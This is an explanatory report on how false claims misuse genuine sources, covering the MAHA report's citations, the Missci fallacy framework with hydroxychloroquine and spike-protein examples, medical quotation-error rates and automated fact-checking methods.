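# Multi-document reasoning for detecting disinformation: why claims that cite real sources can still be false

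## What does it mean for a claim to cite a real source and still be false?

Fact-checkers establish whether a public statement is true and publish their answer with the evidence. Journalists commonly do this by hand, and according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), a single check can take a professional several hours or days. Researchers have therefore tried to automate parts of the work. False statements that cite a genuine scientific paper, official report or news article are difficult for both people and software to check. The cited document is usually on the right topic but does not show what the statement asserts.

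A May 2025 US government report contains several such claims. The Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission, under health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cited more than 500 studies and other sources on the causes of chronic illness. After contacting some of the listed authors, reporters at the Washington news outlet NOTUS wrote in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* that seven of the sources did not appear to exist and that the commission had misread several that did. The commission cited one research review as showing that therapy alone works as well as psychiatric medicine or better. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician on that review, told the reporters that her team had compared newer antidepressants with each other and with placebo, and had not looked at psychotherapy. Another study, which the commission cited on screen time and children's sleep, had college students as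 participants.

### Claim, source, evidence, support

A *claim* is a checkable statement that is either true or false. Guo and colleagues exclude statements such as "I woke up at 7 am today", because nobody can collect evidence for it, and "cubist art is beautiful", because it is a matter of taste. *FactAppeal* (2025), a scheme for labelling news text, distinguishes claims that stand alone from those that rely on an authority. The *cited source* is the document that a claim names or links to as its proof. *Evidence* is any information beyond the claim itself, from the cited source or elsewhere, that bears on whether the claim is true.

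*Support* is harder to define. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test: a source P supports a statement s if an ordinary listener would agree that "According to P, s". In their example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, and the source is an encyclopedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of release (November 1968). The statement passes because a reader can work out his age from these dates, even though the paragraph doesn't give it.

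The test doesn't specify how much of the source the listener has to read, which matters a great deal for misleading citations. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, a study of health claims that misuse scientific papers, discuss the claim that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The study cited for it did find that the related drug chloroquine reduced infection by a coronavirus, but other parts of the same paper show that the experiments involved no human patients and concerned a different virus, SARS-CoV-1. Glockner and colleagues therefore judge an argument against all the relevant content of the publication. By this stricter standard, a document supports a claim if someone who carefully read all of it would accept the claim on that basis. Glockner and colleagues require strong inductive support rather than proof, since claims can rarely be deduced from empirical studies.

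### Falsehood and intent

The terms for false information are less settled. One review of health research found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms, according to the US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025). This report follows a common usage, in which *misinformation* is false or misleading information, whatever the intent of the person spreading it, and *disinformation* is the part of it that someone creates or spreads in order to deceive. The United Nations' *Policy brief 8* (2023) also distinguishes the two by intent, but limits "misinformation" to falsehoods that people pass on in good faith. It adds that the two can be difficult to tell apart in practice, and that no definition is universally accepted.

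The difficulty is worse for software, because a detector usually has little besides the text. The National Academies describe intent as an attribute of the person who creates or shares information, not of the information itself. The wording of the MAHA report doesn't show whether its writers knew what McKenzie's review covered. A deliberate liar and a careless reader could post the same sentence with the same link. Glockner and colleagues note that a person could arrive at a false claim after skimming parts of the cited study, without learning what kind of experiment it described.

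Some researchers have tried to label intent anyway. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, asked trained annotators to judge 1,600 news articles. Two annotators working separately agreed about 85% of the time on whether an article was credible. They agreed about 65% of the time on which of five malicious aims it served, such as undermining public institutions or promoting anti-scientific views. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the second task allows several labels per article and so leaves more room to disagree. Language models, mostly small or older ones, also had limited success at identifying these aims. The best F1 score for each aim was between 0.50 and 0.74, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

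Even a perfect score there would not show that an author lied. The annotators looked for aims only in articles they had already judged to be disinformation, and their labels describe what an article promotes, not whether its author knew it was false. Other projects don't separate deliberate from unintentional falsehoods. *Detecting Manipulated Contents Using Knowledge-Grounded Inference* (2025) leaves the distinction aside because a tool would have to infer motives, and the annotation rules in *PCoT* (2025) label both as "disinformation". So in most of the technical literature, "disinformation detection" means detecting false or misleading content.

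### Existence, support and truth

For any claim that cites a source, a checker can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. A *fabricated source* does not exist, while a *misrepresented source* is a real document cited for something it does not show. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) makes the same distinction for legal writing and reproduces an example from a court filing. The filing cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, but the sentence it quotes from the opinion, which says that a lawyer's duty to supervise is "nondelegable", does not appear there.

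The *citation verdict* is whether the cited source supports the claim, and the *truth verdict* is whether the claim is true given all the available evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, uses "attribution" for the first and "factuality" for the second. The two verdicts vary independently, which gives four combinations. As an invented example, suppose many good trials show that a cold medicine shortens colds in adults by about a day but does not prevent them.

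| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **The cited source supports it** | "The medicine shortens colds in adults." The link leads to a large trial in adults with exactly this result. | "The medicine prevents colds." The link leads to a small trial whose authors report just that, because they mixed up the treated and untreated groups. |
| **The cited source does not support it** | "The medicine shortens colds in adults." The link leads to a study of mice. | "The medicine prevents colds." The link leads to the large trial, in which every participant already had a cold. |

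The case at the bottom right is the main subject here, but the other kinds of error limit what checking a citation can establish. In the example of the small trial with the mixed-up groups, the person citing it has read it correctly and reports it faithfully, so a checker who reads the whole source will find nothing wrong. Only other documents can expose the error. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They avoid judging factuality and say that doing so would also require some measure of the source's quality. Glockner and colleagues assume that the misused publication is trustworthy, and had annotators rate its credibility to check that assumption.

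The study of mice creates the opposite risk, because a program that treated every bad citation as a sign of falsehood would label a true claim false. The *Zubulake* filing may be a real example. According to Verma, the invented quotation reflects general principles discussed in that series of opinions, so the lawyer's statement of law may have been roughly right.

Both verdicts are also matters of degree. The MAHA commission cited a paper for an 800% rise in antipsychotic prescriptions for children between 1993 and 2009. The paper found an eight-fold increase between 1995 and 2005, which is close, but the period is different and an eight-fold increase is strictly a rise of 700%. Some schemes allow for such near misses. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), which covers citations between scientific papers, counts a claim that overreaches a partly supporting source as a minor error, and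 a source on an unrelated topic as a major one. Truth verdicts can also change with time. The National Academies recall that the early consensus was that COVID-19 spread via surfaces, and that it shifted to airborne transmission as evidence accumulated.

### The three standard labels

Automated systems usually express a verdict as one of three labels: *supported*, *refuted*, or *not enough information*. Many researchers prefer the first two to "true" and "false" because, as Guo and colleagues explain, the system often does not assess the evidence itself and can properly report only how the claim relates to it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) states that the method assumes the evidence documents are factual. Such a system should therefore answer "supported" when given the botched trial of the cold medicine.

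A label therefore means little unless the reader knows which documents the system consulted. If the system has only the large trial, it labels the claim that the medicine shortens colds "supported" and the claim that it makes them last longer "refuted". It labels the claim that the medicine prevents colds "not enough information", because everyone in the trial was ill from the start. If the system also has the trials on prevention, it changes that last label to "refuted".

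A real document that someone has stretched to cover a new population or outcome often neither supports nor contradicts the claim. McKenzie's review, for example, contains nothing for or against therapy. The right label, judging by the cited source alone, is "not enough information", which is a serious finding about the citation when a writer has presented the document as proof. A wider search may not settle the claim either. Glockner and colleagues point out that many fact-checking systems rely on counter-evidence, meaning documents that contradict the claim, and that such evidence may not exist. If nobody had ever tested whether the cold medicine prevents colds, a search of the whole literature would turn up no refutation, and the claim would still have no basis.

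### How automated fact-checking usually proceeds

Guo and colleagues describe a sequence of claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, which they divide into a verdict and a justification. In *SoK*, a more recent review of the field, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) add a stage drawn from working practice, in which a new claim is matched against previously checked claims.

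Given a post about the cold medicine, the system first picks out "the medicine prevents colds" as a factual statement that the public would want checked, and discards the jokes and opinions around it. It then searches published fact-checks for the same claim in other words. If it finds none, it retrieves evidence, typically from an encyclopedia or a search engine. A model compares the claim with this evidence and assigns a label. Finally, the system may write a justification. According to Guo and colleagues, this should explain how the evidence led to the verdict and which assumptions were needed, so a list of retrieved passages is not enough.

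Kekatos and colleagues draw on studies of professional fact-checkers to divide their work into nine stages: monitor, select, match, construct, gather, adjudicate, justify, correct and intervene. Automated systems largely lack the *construct* and *correct* stages. *Construct* means putting the claim into a checkable form, with a definite population, period and measure, and *correct* means revising a published verdict when new evidence arrives. The lack of a construct stage matters for misused sources because a claim and its source often differ in these details. For example, one may concern children and the other college students.

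Another weakness of the usual sequence is that it doesn't require the system to open the link in the post. Retrieval starts from the wording of the claim, and the cited source gets no priority in the results. A system built this way might well reach the correct truth verdict on the cold medicine without reaching a citation verdict. A reader who had clicked the link and seen a real trial would then not learn from the system what was wrong with citing it.

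### Why it is not enough that the source exists

Whether a cited source exists is the easiest of the three questions to check automatically. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe, a reference either exists or does not. Their paper, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, matches titles against databases and estimates that scientific papers from 2025 in four large collections contained 146,932 invented references. That estimate covers only 2025, and the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* for 28 November (2026) suggested that such references "may be a thing of the past".

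The same lookup is almost useless against misrepresented sources. Every link in the table above leads to a real document, so a program that tested only for existence would pass all four claims, including the two false ones. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a citation as incorrect when the passage in the cited paper does not support the claim in the citing sentence. Verma expects these errors to matter more as fabricated citations become easier to catch.

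The MAHA report went through this change. After the first story appeared, the administration removed the seven references whose sources could not be found and edited or replaced at least 18 citations in all, according to NOTUS. For the claim that psychotherapy works better than medication for children, the commission substituted an overview by the psychologist Pim Cuijpers. The overview is real, but Cuijpers told the reporters that the new citation was wrong too.

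## How is a genuine source made to seem to support a false claim?

Glockner and colleagues treat a false claim that cites a genuine source as an argument with missing steps. The source provides the evidence and the claim is the conclusion, but the conclusion follows only if the reader accepts one or more unstated assumptions. A checker who looks at the claim alone will not find these assumptions. Missci is both a model for writing them out, so that someone can challenge them, and a collection of real arguments that annotators reconstructed this way.

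### The parts of the argument

A reconstruction begins with the *kernel of truth*, the accurate statement in the source that the claim starts from. In writing it, the annotators included everything in the source that made the claim more plausible and left out everything that made it less plausible.

The second part, the *context*, is omitted content from the same source that undermines the claim. Each piece of context exposes a *reasoning gap*, a step from source to claim that holds only under a false assumption. The annotators recorded that assumption as a *false premise* and gave it a *fallacy class*, a label for the kind of error.

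In the paper's notation, S is the source, p₀ is the kernel, c̄ is the claim, and a bar marks something false. Each gap has three elements: the context sᵢ that reveals it, the false premise p̄ᵢ that bridges it, and the fallacy class fᵢ. The source supports the claim only when combined with all the false premises (S ⇏ c̄, but S + p̄₁ + … + p̄ₙ ⇒ c̄), so a checker who refutes any one of them has shown that the source does not support the claim.

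Some unstated steps are harmless. One claim in the collection, that cucumber kills lung cancer cells, is based on a finding that a substance called cucurbitacin B promoted the death of lung tumour cells. The unstated step, that cucumbers contain cucurbitacin B, is true. The annotators recorded such steps separately as hidden premises rather than as gaps.

### The hydroxychloroquine claim, step by step

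By May 2020 several websites were claiming that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had established 15 years earlier that chloroquine, a malaria drug, stops coronaviruses, and that its derivative hydroxychloroquine would treat and prevent COVID-19. Their source was a real laboratory study by Vincent, Bergeron and colleagues (2005), *Chloroquine is a potent inhibitor of SARS coronavirus infection and spread*. The team treated primate cells with chloroquine for about a day and then exposed them to SARS-CoV-1, the virus that caused the SARS outbreak that began in 2002. Infection fell by 28% at the lowest dose, by 53% at ten times that dose and by 100% at a hundred times. The drug also worked when the team added it five hours after infection, but only at a higher concentration.

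Chloroquine did reduce infection with a coronavirus, but the claim that it cures COVID-19 depends on three further assumptions. Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) identify them in *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, an extension of Missci.

| The study | The claim | False premise | Fallacy class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in a laboratory | Patients | What works in cells works in people, because people are made of cells. | Fallacy of composition |
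| SARS-CoV-1 | SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19 | The two viruses respond to the drug in the same way. | False equivalence |
| Chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine | The two drugs have the same effect. | False equivalence |

Calling the second and third premises false is a little strong. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback notes in *Blog posts inaccurately claim that a 2005 NIH study demonstrated the effectiveness* of chloroquine that the two viruses share only 79% of their genetic sequence, but also that a later experiment did find an effect of chloroquine on SARS-CoV-2 in cell culture. *Emerging preclinical evidence does not support broad use of hydroxychloroquine* reports that both drugs inhibit both viruses in simple cell cultures. The two premises therefore turned out to be roughly right for cells in a dish, though nobody could have learned that from the 2005 paper.

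The step from cells to patients failed. The same paper on preclinical evidence reports that neither drug appeared to stop the virus from multiplying in animals or in more complex models of human tissue. Science Feedback notes that chloroquine had already failed against Ebola and influenza in animals and against chikungunya in patients, which was reason for caution.

Vincent and colleagues were open about the limits of their work, but a hasty reader could miss them. The title doesn't mention cell culture. The abstract does, but it also suggests "both prophylactic and therapeutic advantage", meaning the drug might both prevent and treat the disease. In the body of the paper, the team calls for animal tests as the next step.

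In 2022 the physician Meryl Nass made the same leap from a different source, citing a 2014 study in support of hydroxychloroquine. According to Science Feedback, the researchers in that study had screened 290 drugs for activity against two older coronaviruses, again in cell culture. A checker who has described a gap between a source and a claim can therefore expect to see it again.

### Two false premises for one gap

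Sometimes more than one line of reasoning could connect a genuine source to a false claim. In October 2021 the virologists Hui Jiang and Ya-Fang Mei published an experiment in which they made cells overproduce the spike protein of SARS-CoV-2. They reported that the protein hindered the repair of damaged DNA. The website Natural News used the study as evidence that COVID-19 vaccines destroy the immune system and cause cancer, although, as Science Feedback notes, the study did not address cancer.

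In the argument as Glockner and colleagues summarize it, the finding is that the viral spike protein inhibits DNA repair, and the claim is that the vaccines do so. But the experiment concerned the virus's protein, not the one the body makes after vaccination. A person can still reach the claim through either of two errors. They can overlook the difference and treat "the spike protein" as a single thing, which Missci classes as *ambiguity*, or they can accept that there are two proteins but assume that they behave alike, which is *false equivalence*. A reader can't tell from the claim which error its author relied on.

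The choice affects what a correction needs to include. Someone who has overlooked the difference only needs to hear that there are two proteins, but someone who believes that both behave alike will want evidence that they don't, which has to come from outside the study.

Part of this leap was already in the source. The journal withdrew the paper in May 2022, after the first author reported problems with the experimental design. According to the notice, *Retraction* (Jiang and Mei, 2022), the paper's statements about adaptive immunity were misleading because the authors had done no experiments on it, and its conclusions on vaccine safety were unvalidated because they had not studied the full-length spike vaccine. Missci's assumption that the source is trustworthy is therefore shaky here, though it holds better for the collection as a whole. The annotators found no sign of trouble with the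 source in 123 of 184 arguments. In the other 61, they noted at least one warning sign. The most common were that scientists had criticised the study or that it was still a preprint (a paper published before peer review), neither of which shows that a study is wrong.

### The principle of total evidence

New facts can weaken or defeat an inductive argument, which makes its conclusion probable rather than certain, but they cannot invalidate a deductive proof. Suppose that 90% of people who take a cold medicine are well within a week. This seems to be good evidence for the medicine, but only until we learn that 90% of people who take nothing are also well within a week. The *principle of total evidence* therefore requires anyone reasoning inductively to consider all the relevant evidence available.

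Missci assumes that a writer who cites a paper must account for all of it. If writers could choose which parts to count, the statement that chloroquine reduced infection with a coronavirus would be respectable evidence for the COVID-19 claim. Only the rest of the paper reveals the gaps in that argument.

The principle also determines which error the annotators record. Someone who only skimmed the 2005 study ignored part of the source, which is a different fallacy from reasoning from cells to people. Glockner and colleagues still record the step from cells to people, because they want the assumptions that someone would need to reach the claim after reading all the relevant content. The model therefore describes the reasoning needed to get from the source to the claim, not what the claimant was thinking.

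Missci limits the evidence for each claim to the publication it cites. The annotators ignored gaps that only other documents could reveal and excluded claims that follow validly from a mistaken source. The annotations therefore show only whether the cited publication supports the claim, a kind of check that Glockner and colleagues call necessary but not sufficient for judging a claim.

### Nine kinds of false premise

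Glockner and colleagues took their fallacy classes from a reference book on logical fallacies and from earlier work on climate-change denial. They kept only errors that break the link between evidence and conclusion. This excluded personal attacks, changes of subject and emotional language, which are common in propaganda but don't make a study appear to support a claim. The team later merged classes that annotators could not tell apart, which left nine. The examples below are invented and again concern the cold medicine, which shortened colds in adults by about a day in a large trial.

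| Fallacy class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacy of exclusion (cherry-picking) | Ignoring relevant evidence that goes against the conclusion | "Patients at one hospital in the trial got no benefit, so the medicine doesn't work." (Patients at the other 19 did.) |
| False equivalence | Treating two things that share a trait as if they were the same | "Flu is a respiratory infection too, so the medicine shortens flu." |
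| Causal oversimplification | Taking a sequence or association for a cause, or one cause for the only one | "People who keep the medicine at home have fewer colds, so it prevents them." |
| Hasty generalisation | Drawing a conclusion from too few cases | "Three patients were well the next morning, so it cures colds overnight." |
| Biased sample | Drawing a conclusion about everyone from an untypical group | "Young soldiers tolerated it well, so it is safe for the elderly." |
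| Fallacy of composition | Assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole, or the reverse | "Colds were a day shorter on average, so yours will be a day shorter." |
| Ambiguity | Using an unclear term, or one term in two senses | "The authors call it effective, so it prevents colds." (They meant effective at shortening them.) |
| Impossible expectations | Rejecting something useful because it is not perfect | "Some patients were still ill after a week, so it is useless." |
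| False dilemma | Allowing only two possibilities when there are more | "It doesn't prevent colds, so it does nothing." |

The *fallacy of exclusion*, or omission, is the most common class in Missci, and together with false equivalence it makes up 45% of the labels. One reason is that some sources contradict the claim. Health Feedback, Science Feedback's site for health claims, reviewed a study that people had cited as proof that vaccines damage blood vessels. One of its reviewers pointed out that the study had concluded the opposite, that antibodies from vaccination protect against this damage. No assumption about proteins or patients leads from that conclusion to the claim, so anyone who cites the study for the claim has to leave the conclusion out.

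The other reason is that omission fits almost any case. Every piece of context in Missci undermines the claim, so every false premise also involves ignoring something. Glockner and colleagues told their annotators to prefer a more specific class wherever one applied, but the label still became a fallback for cases that fitted nowhere else. Their example is a claim that the effectiveness of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine "dropped from 100% to 20%". The figures concern infection, and the claim ignores the vaccine's continuing high effectiveness against severe disease. That could be omission or false equivalence between mild and severe illness. So "something relevant is missing" will often be a correct answer, but it is of very little use to the reader unless the system also identifies what is missing.

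### How the dataset came about

Glockner and colleagues started from 527 Health Feedback articles about inaccurate claims, published up to January 2023. These contained 8,695 links to journals, government sites and similar sources. Annotators read the links in context and marked 208, or 2.4%, as leading to a publication that the claim misrepresented. Most links in a fact-check lead to background reading or to evidence against the claim. After the team merged duplicates and dropped nine cases they could not reconstruct satisfactorily, 184 arguments remained, most of them about COVID-19. These arguments contain 435 reasoning gaps, with one to five in each and an average of 2.4. The hydroxychloroquine claim has three, which is fairly typical.

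Three master's students, two in biology and one in linguistics, annotated the arguments, with at least two working on each. They took both the kernel and the gaps from the fact-checkers' explanations, so they did not have to read the misused studies. Relying on these explanations kept out trivial mismatches but also made the gaps look easier to find than they are.

For the 2024 extension, annotators searched the original studies behind 114 of the arguments for passages that expressed each kernel and each piece of context. Glockner and colleagues report that the annotators found such passages for 77% of these statements. Of the rest, 42% concerned something the study lacked. In one case, the researchers had no comparison group without masks. Researchers who are not investigating whether masks work have no reason to mention that they had no such group, so a program that searches the paper for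 a revealing sentence will find nothing.

### What the annotators disagreed about

Before the team combined their answers, the annotators often chose different fallacy classes for the same gap. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two earlier studies of fallacies in misinformation had found similar values on a related measure. Agreement was higher, at 0.73, on the simpler question of whether a link led to a misrepresented publication. The annotators also missed some gaps, with one person working alone finding on average 72.5% of those in the final version of an argument.

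A detector's label can therefore differ from the reference answer and still be correct. The spike-protein argument has two acceptable labels, and a test that allowed only one would mark a correct answer as wrong. To avoid this, Missci accepts any of the classes that annotators considered interchangeable. Gaps that a detector finds but the reference lacks are also hard to score, because they may still be real.

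Recent models show the same pattern. *Beyond Verdicts* (Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou, 2026) compared how experts and three language models explained what was wrong with 84 claims from the Missci collection. Any two of the models agreed only moderately on the fallacy class, with a Cohen's kappa (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.43 to 0.51. Only 19% of GPT-5's lines of reasoning matched the expert's in both class and content, but about 82% were acceptable once the researchers also admitted different reasoning that was grounded in the cited study, relevant to the claim and sufficient to reject it. The 82% may be too high, because the three models also judged relevance and sufficiency. Even so, a detector will look much worse if it has to reproduce one expert's explanation than if it only has to give a sound one.

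It makes more sense, then, to judge a system by the false premise it writes than by the fallacy class it assigns to that premise. A reader can use the sentence "this assumes that the vaccine's protein acts like the virus's" without knowing whether the fallacy is called ambiguity. In 2024 Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 short summaries of the kernel and the context and asked it for both the premise and the class. They judged that 67% to 87% of its premises would bridge the gap, depending on the prompt, but it also named a class that matched its own premise in only about half of all cases.

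A different set of classes might produce more agreement. Liu and colleagues sort wrong citations in scientific papers into nine types, such as altered numbers and overgeneralisation, and report kappas of 0.63 and 0.76. However, their samples were small, and people had introduced most of the errors on purpose.

All of these figures come from claims already known to be false, but real systems also have to handle sound ones. A single study rarely supports a general statement without some extrapolation, so many claims that scientists would accept also have a "gap" behind them. In Missci, the fact-checkers had already decided which gaps were serious. A detector has to decide that itself, and the agreement of 0.52 on the type of error does not measure how consistently people would judge which gaps are serious.

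### News articles and official databases

Missci covers only scientific publications, but the same parts appear in the misuse of other documents, as the chloroquine story shows. In July 2020 social media users shared a screenshot of an article excerpt with the claim that Anthony Fauci, then the best-known US government scientist on COVID-19, had written in 2005 that hydroxychloroquine was effective against SARS. Snopes explains in *Did Fauci Say in 2005 Virology Journal That Hydroxychloroquine Can Treat SARS?* (2020) that the excerpt came from an opinion piece by Bryan Fischer, a former director of the American Family Association, who was giving his own interpretation of the 2005 study. Both the opinion piece and the study were real, but the claim needed the false premise that they were the same document. A shortened quotation can mislead in a similar way by leaving out the context, as when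 a doctor says "the medicine is dangerous if you take ten times the dose" and a post ends the quotation after "dangerous".

The websites also wrongly described the 2005 paper as an NIH study. Its authors worked at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and at a research institute in Montreal, and their funding came from Canada. Science Feedback suggests that the mistake may have arisen because the paper appears in PubMed, a database that the NIH maintains. PubMed lists more than 30 million publications, and a listing does not mean that the NIH carried out, funded or endorsed the work. If so, the claim rests on a true fact, that an NIH website lists the paper, and a false premise, that the NIH stands behind whatever it lists.

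The 2005 study was also an old document that people applied to a new event, COVID-19. People can do the same with news just by sharing an old article again. Suppose someone posts a five-year-old report that pharmacies have run out of the cold medicine, with the comment "Pharmacies have run out". The false premise is that the situation has not changed, and the only context that matters is the date. A program that compares the comment with the body of the article but ignores the date would conclude that the article fully supports it.

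A headline can misrepresent its own article. Like the title of the chloroquine paper, it can drop the condition on which a finding depends, and some headlines contradict the article beneath them. In an invented example, "Cold medicine linked to heart attacks" appears above a report in which the link disappears once the researchers allow for age. Someone who cites the article for its headline quotes it accurately but still misrepresents it. Sometimes a press release distorts the research before a journalist writes about it. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* cites studies that compared press releases with the scientific papers behind them and found exaggerated claims in a third of the releases and exaggerated advice in 40%. A journalist who faithfully follows such a release will misreport the research.

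Fake news stories often mix altered details with invented ones, and the model fits only the altered ones. In *MisSpans* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 280 fake stories, sentence by sentence, with the genuine reports they resembled. They separated details that conflicted with the genuine report from details that had no counterpart in it. A changed profit figure is partly based on fact, because the company did publish results, but a made-up resignation is not, and no false premise about the genuine report would lead to it. Even these trained annotators had trouble deciding whether to mark a passage as one long invention or as several small alterations.

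Raw incident reports are official data that are especially tempting to misuse. Suppose a medicines regulator invites doctors and patients to report any illness that follows the use of a drug, and 400 people report dizziness after taking a cold medicine. The post "Government data: cold medicine has made 400 people dizzy" has an accurate number and a genuine official source, but it falsely assumes that whatever follows the medicine is caused by it. This fallacy is called causal oversimplification. To expose the error, a checker needs to know that nobody has established the cause of each case, how many people took the medicine, and how many people with colds feel dizzy without taking it. The first fact may be in the notes to the database, but the other two are probably in different documents.

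## How common is this, and does a citation make people believe?

It is hard to say what share of false claims misuse a genuine source. Researchers have mostly counted related things, and their figures are easy to mistake for that share.

### Reworked and invented material

In the Reuters Institute's *Types, sources, and claims of COVID-19 misinformation* (2020), Brennen and colleagues sorted 225 items that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading in the first three months of 2020. They classed 59% as "reconfigured", meaning that someone had twisted, relabelled or edited existing and often true information, and 38% as completely fabricated.

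The 59% covers much more than misused citations. It includes photographs and videos with a false description (24% of the sample), such as a 2017 picture of vegan food left on a Texas shop shelf, which a post presented as a scene of coronavirus panic buying. It also includes a few doctored images. The largest group, "misleading content" (29%), is closer to citation misuse, but one of its examples is a widely shared list of medical tips that relied on the authority of somebody's uncle rather than a document. The list mixed sound advice about washing hands with the false statement that the virus dies at 26 or 27 degrees.

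The reconfigured items also attracted 87% of the social media interactions in the sample, against 12% for the fabricated ones. This may have more to do with who posted them than with how they were made, since politicians, celebrities and other public figures accounted for 20% of the items but 69% of the interactions. The Reuters Institute team found engagement data for only 145 items. They call the difference between reconfigured and fabricated content statistically significant, but the test result they report (t = 1.24 with 137 degrees of freedom) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.2, well above the usual 0.05 threshold.

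The Missci collection gives a rougher but more relevant estimate. Its annotators found 208 links to misrepresented publications in 527 Health Feedback articles. Some articles may contain several such links, so at most about 39% of the articles linked to one. The share is presumably lower among election rumours, for example, where people have fewer studies to misuse.

FBK Magazine, from an Italian research institute, describes an analysis of Twitter in which 19.64% of the users who shared unreliable content also shared science. The magazine suggests that these users borrow the authority of science to support their own narratives. Some probably do, but the figure also includes anyone who shared both kinds of content without using one to support the other.

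### Wrong citations in medical papers

The evidence on how often scientists misreport their sources is much better. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, Jergas and Baethge (2015) combined 28 studies of references in the medical literature and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and 11.9% seriously wrong. A "quotation" here is any statement a writer attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

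A serious error usually means that the source does not support the statement at all. Checkers in one early study found a claim that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, citing sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Their example of a minor error is a paper that referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

Baethge and Jergas (2025) updated their earlier estimate in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, which covers 46 studies and 32,074 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong and 8.0% are seriously wrong. Most of the drop from their earlier estimate comes from a change in how they count, and they found no trend in the error rate over the four decades that the studies span.

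Many of the original studies report how many references they checked but not how many statements relied on each one. Papers use each reference about 1.56 times on average, so if a study finds 25 errors after checking 100 references, those errors are spread over about 156 statements, and the error rate is 16% rather than 25%. Baethge and Jergas made this correction for 22 studies that didn't report the number of statements. When they applied the same method to their original 28 studies, the old estimate of 25.4% fell to 17.0%.

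The correction may be too strong. The corrected studies average 12.7%, while the 24 that needed no correction average 21.5%. Baethge and Jergas think their figures are more likely too low than too high. Results also vary widely between studies, and they calculate that the result of a new study of the same kind could be anywhere from 5% to 46%.

Invented references are far rarer than misrepresented sources. Practical Neurology reports that an audit of biomedical papers found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. If a typical paper contains 30 quotations, which is a plausible assumption, a serious error rate of 8% means two or three misrepresented sources per paper, hundreds of times as many. The audit did not estimate how many invented references it missed, but it would have to have missed nearly all of them to account for the difference.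 In computer science, Liu and colleagues cite a count of nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025.

### Why scientists' errors do not measure disinformation

These studies don't show that a sixth of citations, in medicine or elsewhere, are disinformation. A wrong citation can accompany a true statement, like the study of mice cited for a medicine that does shorten colds. The total also includes misquoted numbers and "secondary quotations", in which a writer credits a finding to a review article that only mentions it. Readers of a paper with such errors may still form an accurate belief.

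Carelessness can explain many misleading citations. In *Misplaced trust*, a study of why people believe pseudoscience, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracin (2021) suggest that politicians who promoted hydroxychloroquine may have relied on a retracted paper in *The Lancet*. But that paper linked the drug to more deaths, so it gave no support for promoting it. The remark is an aside in the introduction and does not affect the experiments, and it gives no reason to suspect that the researchers meant to deceive anyone.

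Baethge and Jergas also left out studies of advertisements and websites, where much health misinformation circulates. Someone who wants to persuade the public that a vaccine is dangerous chooses a source for that purpose, so the error rate among such citations could be far higher than 17%.

The medical figures still help anyone building a detector estimate how often it would flag honest mistakes. A program that treated every seriously wrong citation as a sign of disinformation would raise about eight false alarms per hundred quotations in ordinary medical papers, even if it read every source correctly.

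### Public cases from 2025 and 2026

Cases that reach the news can't show how often this happens either, because they are discovered only when somebody looks up the references. But they show that a single official document can contain both invented and misread sources.

The MAHA report of May 2025 contained both kinds, and the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, blamed formatting for the problems. Formatting errors might explain a garbled title or a dead link, but not the complaints of McKenzie and Cuijpers, who said that the commission had cited their real work for claims it did not support.

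A month later Kennedy's department sent Congress a document defending its changes to COVID-19 vaccine recommendations. *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (Geigner, 2026), an openly hostile post on the blog Techdirt, lists three faults in the document's sources. Some studies were unpublished, some carried a warning that nobody should cite them yet, and the contents of others were completely different from what the department claimed. Only the last group are clearly misrepresented, because a writer can report an unpublished study correctly even though it may be weak evidence.

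In August 2026 the federal judge Christopher Cooper temporarily blocked the health department's new conditions on grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. The conditions favoured abstinence over contraception. Cooper wrote that the grant documents referred to studies that appeared not to exist or not to support the statements they were cited for, which he called a "hallmark" of AI-generated citations. According to the account that Geigner quotes, two of seven cited articles appeared to be entirely made up, and three others were not in the journals named. Those three might be invented, or they might be real articles attributed to the wrong journal. The numbers don't show how many of the seven were real studies that the department had misread. The opening of the report by HealthDay (2026) mentions only the studies that appear not to exist and leaves out those that appeared not to support the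 statements.

The department did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Education Week (2026). Its lawyers had argued in court that the lawsuit was premature and that the plaintiffs lacked standing, but those arguments do not address the criticism of the citations. They had some success on other points. K-12 Dive reports that Cooper, unsure whether the court had jurisdiction, did not order the department to restore the grants it had already terminated.

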